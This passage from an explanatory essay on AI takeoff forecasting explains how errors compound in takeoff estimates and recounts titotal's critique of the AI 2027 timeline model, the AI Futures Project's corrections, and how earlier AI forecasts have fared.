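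Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it is only partly independent of the earlier work. Still, it shows that researchers inside and outside the leading companies now consider an explosion plausible enough to prepare for. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and say policymakers should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. After full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

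To find out whether such a workforce would be enough, they want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies. These would include how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues lacked this information and had to assume a return to research of 1.

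## Why do these forecasts sound surer than they are?

Every takeoff forecast relies on several assumed values, such as the return to research, and errors in them compound. Readers usually see only a date, or a range of dates from a simulation, and that range covers only the uncertainties the forecaster thought to include.

### Errors that multiply

Suppose takeoff means a gain of 6 SDs. With b in SDs per OOM and g in OOMs a year, its length in years is

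T = 6 / (b × g)

Given the estimates from exams, Go and brains, any value of b from 1 to 4 is defensible. A plausible range for g is 0.5 to 2, depending on whether compute growth slows or AI speeds up research.

| | 0.5 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year | 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD per OOM | 12 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 2 SDs per OOM | 6 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 SDs per OOM | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0.75 years |

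Each of the two inputs is uncertain by a factor of 4, so the forecast length of takeoff is uncertain by a factor of 16. Three cells in the table give a takeoff of three years, so two forecasters can agree on the length even when their estimates of both inputs differ by a factor of 4.

T reaches the extremes of 0.75 and 12 years only if both inputs are far off in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, and each range is an 80% interval on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval for T is about 1.1 to 8 years. But the errors may not be independent. Greenblatt expects b to rise once AI is well past human level, which is also when AI research would raise g.

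Even the best guess depends on how the forecaster averages. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, 2.5 SDs per OOM and 1.25 OOMs per year, gives a takeoff of 1.9 years. Using the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2 and 1, gives 3 years. Averaging the shortest and longest takeoffs gives 6.4 years. All three estimates assume that superintelligence is 6 SDs away. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 12 SDs away, the full range is about four and a half months to 24 years.

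### What a confidence interval leaves out

A forecaster who fits a line to data can calculate a confidence interval for its slope. The usual calculation assumes that the true trend is a straight line and that the points scatter around it at random, so the interval reflects only how far that scatter could have shifted the slope. More data make the interval narrower even if the true trend is a curve.

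Ho and colleagues, for example, fitted a single straight line to the best models' scores, and its slope has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. When they let the line bend once, both new slopes (0.35 and 0.69) fell outside that interval.

The difference grows when the line is extended into a forecast. The straight line gives a time horizon of 2.6 to 30 weeks in October 2028. From the same starting point, three years at the faster slope would give about 79 weeks, and three years at the slower slope about 2 weeks. Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and warn that slower compute growth or AI's help with research could break the trend, but the range of 2.6 to 30 weeks doesn't account for either possibility.

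### Six curves through the same points

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. It came with forecasting models, code and long appendices, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Two months later, titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the timeline model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and pointed out that 2027 wasn't the median forecast of the people who wrote the story.

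The simpler of the project's two methods extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding job at a leading company much faster and more cheaply than people can. One of the two main forecasters put the required horizon at 1.5 months and the other at 10 years. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and expected it to double in 4.5 months. They gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

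The doubling times on that curve are 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. They add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting horizon doesn't affect this sum, so even a model that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

The forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 5%, the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and at 20% it would take 22.5 months. Yet the forecasters used exactly 10% and a starting horizon of exactly 15 minutes in every simulation, so the smooth spread of dates from thousands of simulations does not reflect uncertainty about either number.

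To show how little METR's 11 data points constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. In one, the AI Futures curve, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The other accelerates more gently. Both fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first reaches an infinite time horizon, while the second reaches a few months.

The critique also includes six possible futures, with the date on which each would reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

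| Curve | 1.5-month threshold | 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, including AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

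Some of these curves fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore the early models, and titotal endorses none of them. No company had announced a superhuman coder by mid-2026, so the top two rows already look wrong, at least for the lower threshold. The remaining forecasts range from 2027 to never.

Parts of AI 2027's presentation made its forecast look better supported than it was. A graph that project members shared as the prediction didn't come from the forecasting model, so checking new results against it didn't test the forecast. The graph left out METR's two earliest data points, and one version put the latest point at 30 minutes instead of 15. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model, and later agreed that it wasn't representative.

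The project's preferred method had a similar gap between the published analysis and the forecast. Its write-up included an S-shaped curve, fitted to scores on a set of machine learning research tasks called RE-Bench, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The simulations used dates chosen by each forecaster instead of that estimate, and one forecaster's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% range. Lifland said the fit had informed their choices, and the forecasters defended adjusting such results by judgement. Such adjustments are reasonable, but a reader who saw the curve would probably have assumed that it produced the dates.

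### What the forecasters changed

The longest reply is AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025. The project agreed that many curves fit the data, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important mistake was a bug in how the model interpolated AI's contribution to research speed between now and the arrival of the superhuman coder. According to titotal, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

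Fixing that bug alone would have moved the median date by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The AI Futures Project kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. If effective compute is finite when such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second argument is that long projects depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long project to another, so extending the horizon from 1,000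 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

The first argument is persuasive about where the curve ends, but a forecast also depends on when the curve starts to bend. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, he judged that each doubling of the time horizon takes 0.93 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the last. Comparing weeks with years, he got 0.7. If the factor stays constant at d, the horizon reaches infinity after 1/(1 − d) times the orders of magnitude that the first doubling takes, which is about 14 times for 0.93 and 3.3 times for 0.7. He settled on 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly.

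The project's better answer to the nanosecond example was that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, so that AI passes a 15-minute horizon at the same pace as before. This deals with the absurd case, but the forecast date still depends heavily on how quickly the doubling times shrink.

The disagreement doesn't extend to every measure of ability. The project's best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index will keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, even though its members reject the equivalent assumption for time horizons.

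AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger revision at the end of that month. With Lifland's median inputs and the accelerating curve, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project broke down this five-year shift by cause.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
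| Slower growth of compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Including the compute needed for experiments | about 1 year |

Slower progress than expected on METR's 80% horizon accounts for only 0.6 years of the shift to later dates. The project acknowledges that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, to which the old model by definition gave 50%. Readers could not have anticipated this change from the old range of dates, because the simulations all shared the same mistakes.

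The takeoff forecast changed even more. In the old model, once AI had automated research, each doubling of its contribution to research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of progress, each doubling takes 20% more time than the one before. The typical outcome changed from a software feedback loop that accelerates by itself to one that doesn't, although no takeoff had happened in between. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the new simulations.

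The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland adds uncertainty that the simulations don't capture. He moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and put his 90th percentile at 2085 instead of the model's 2062. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed his date by five years, to 2034. Also assuming the faster doubling time of recent models brought it back to 2030.

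### How have forecasts done so far?

Trend-based forecasts have sometimes predicted too little progress. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made with their method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as a hard test because it marks the arrival of reasoning models, which set every record over the following year. The small error is encouraging given such a major change in methods, but the test covers just one year, and they designed it after seeing the results.

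In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress on the quantitative measures in its *AI 2027* scenario had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive around March 2028. That estimate assumes the ratio stays the same, although the scenario has progress speeding up sharply once AI does the research.

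Individual predictions came closer. In the AI 2027 scenario, coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September, about a month late.

Some of the apparent delay in the grade comes from wrong starting values rather than slow progress. The AI Futures Project said when discussing the results that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, before a METR study found that AI tools had slowed some developers down. By late 2025, its estimate of that help had only reached the level it had assumed for the start of the year. How much AI helps researchers is also the input that matters most for takeoff, and it is among the hardest to measure. One reader noted that users of Claude Opus 4.6 had reported speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%.

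Experts who relied on judgement have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) predicted AI scores on three benchmarks.

| Test | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
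|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows the same pattern. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though later scores could be lower because the test's questions change over time.

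Some forecasts have been accurate or too high, however. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Enthusiasts have also greatly overestimated progress. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. For the same year, another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but none did. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) counts three major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay as on track so far, one as wrong and four as undecided.

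### Why extrapolate at all?

The benchmark record gives some support to people who extend trends. Informed sceptics could always name a reason for progress to stall, but the most careful forecasters were the furthest off on the three tests in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster who extended the trend line in September 2024 would have come close but still guessed too low.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar case from older predictions. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg extrapolated computing power around 2000 and put human-level AI in the late 2020s, which sounds far less strange now than it did then. But those dates haven't arrived, so the predictions can't count as successes yet. Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. The project also limits its confidence with a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long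 again as it has lasted so far. METR's data begin in 2019, so the rule would justify extrapolating for several more years but not thirty.

Explicit models also have an advantage over an expert's hunch, because other people can find their errors. The *AI 2027* code was public, so titotal could discover that a 10% assumption was driving the date. Someone who says that human-level AI is decades away is also making assumptions about growth rates, but critics have no code to read. However, Lifland now thinks his hunch was closer than his first model. He had guessed that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, while the model's output was December 2028.

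Refusing to forecast doesn't avoid the problem either. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. If they ignore AI because its future is too uncertain, they are in practice betting that it will progress slowly. titotal recommends plans that would work across a wide range of outcomes. *The practical value of flawed models* replies that someone who is extremely uncertain should still see a real chance of human-level AI within our lifetimes, and that most people are doing nothing to prepare for it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

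These are good reasons to build models and to take early dates seriously, but they don't justify a narrow range of dates. The two sides disagree about this less than they seem to. Both would tell the student to choose a plan that doesn't depend on one curve being right.

### Benchmarks have a past, takeoff doesn't

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores can check the result within a year and correct the method, but there are no earlier takeoffs to learn from. A takeoff forecaster must also predict how AI will improve beyond the best human when AI is doing the research. Every successful benchmark forecast so far comes from a period when people did most of the research.

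Forecasters who predict benchmark scores well can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected it before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But a forecaster can expect scores to rise just as fast and still expect human-level AI much later, because they think the tests capture less of what matters. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders expect slower change. If both sides predict the same scores for next year, the results can't settle that disagreement.

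Kokotajlo trusts his group's model less for takeoff than for the date of automated coding. At the end of 2025, he expected little evidence about takeoff to appear over the following year, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs. He also worried that METR might stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because it costs more to create longer tasks and to measure how long people take on them. Forecasters would then have no way to tell whether the horizon was growing toward infinity or still doubling at a steady pace.
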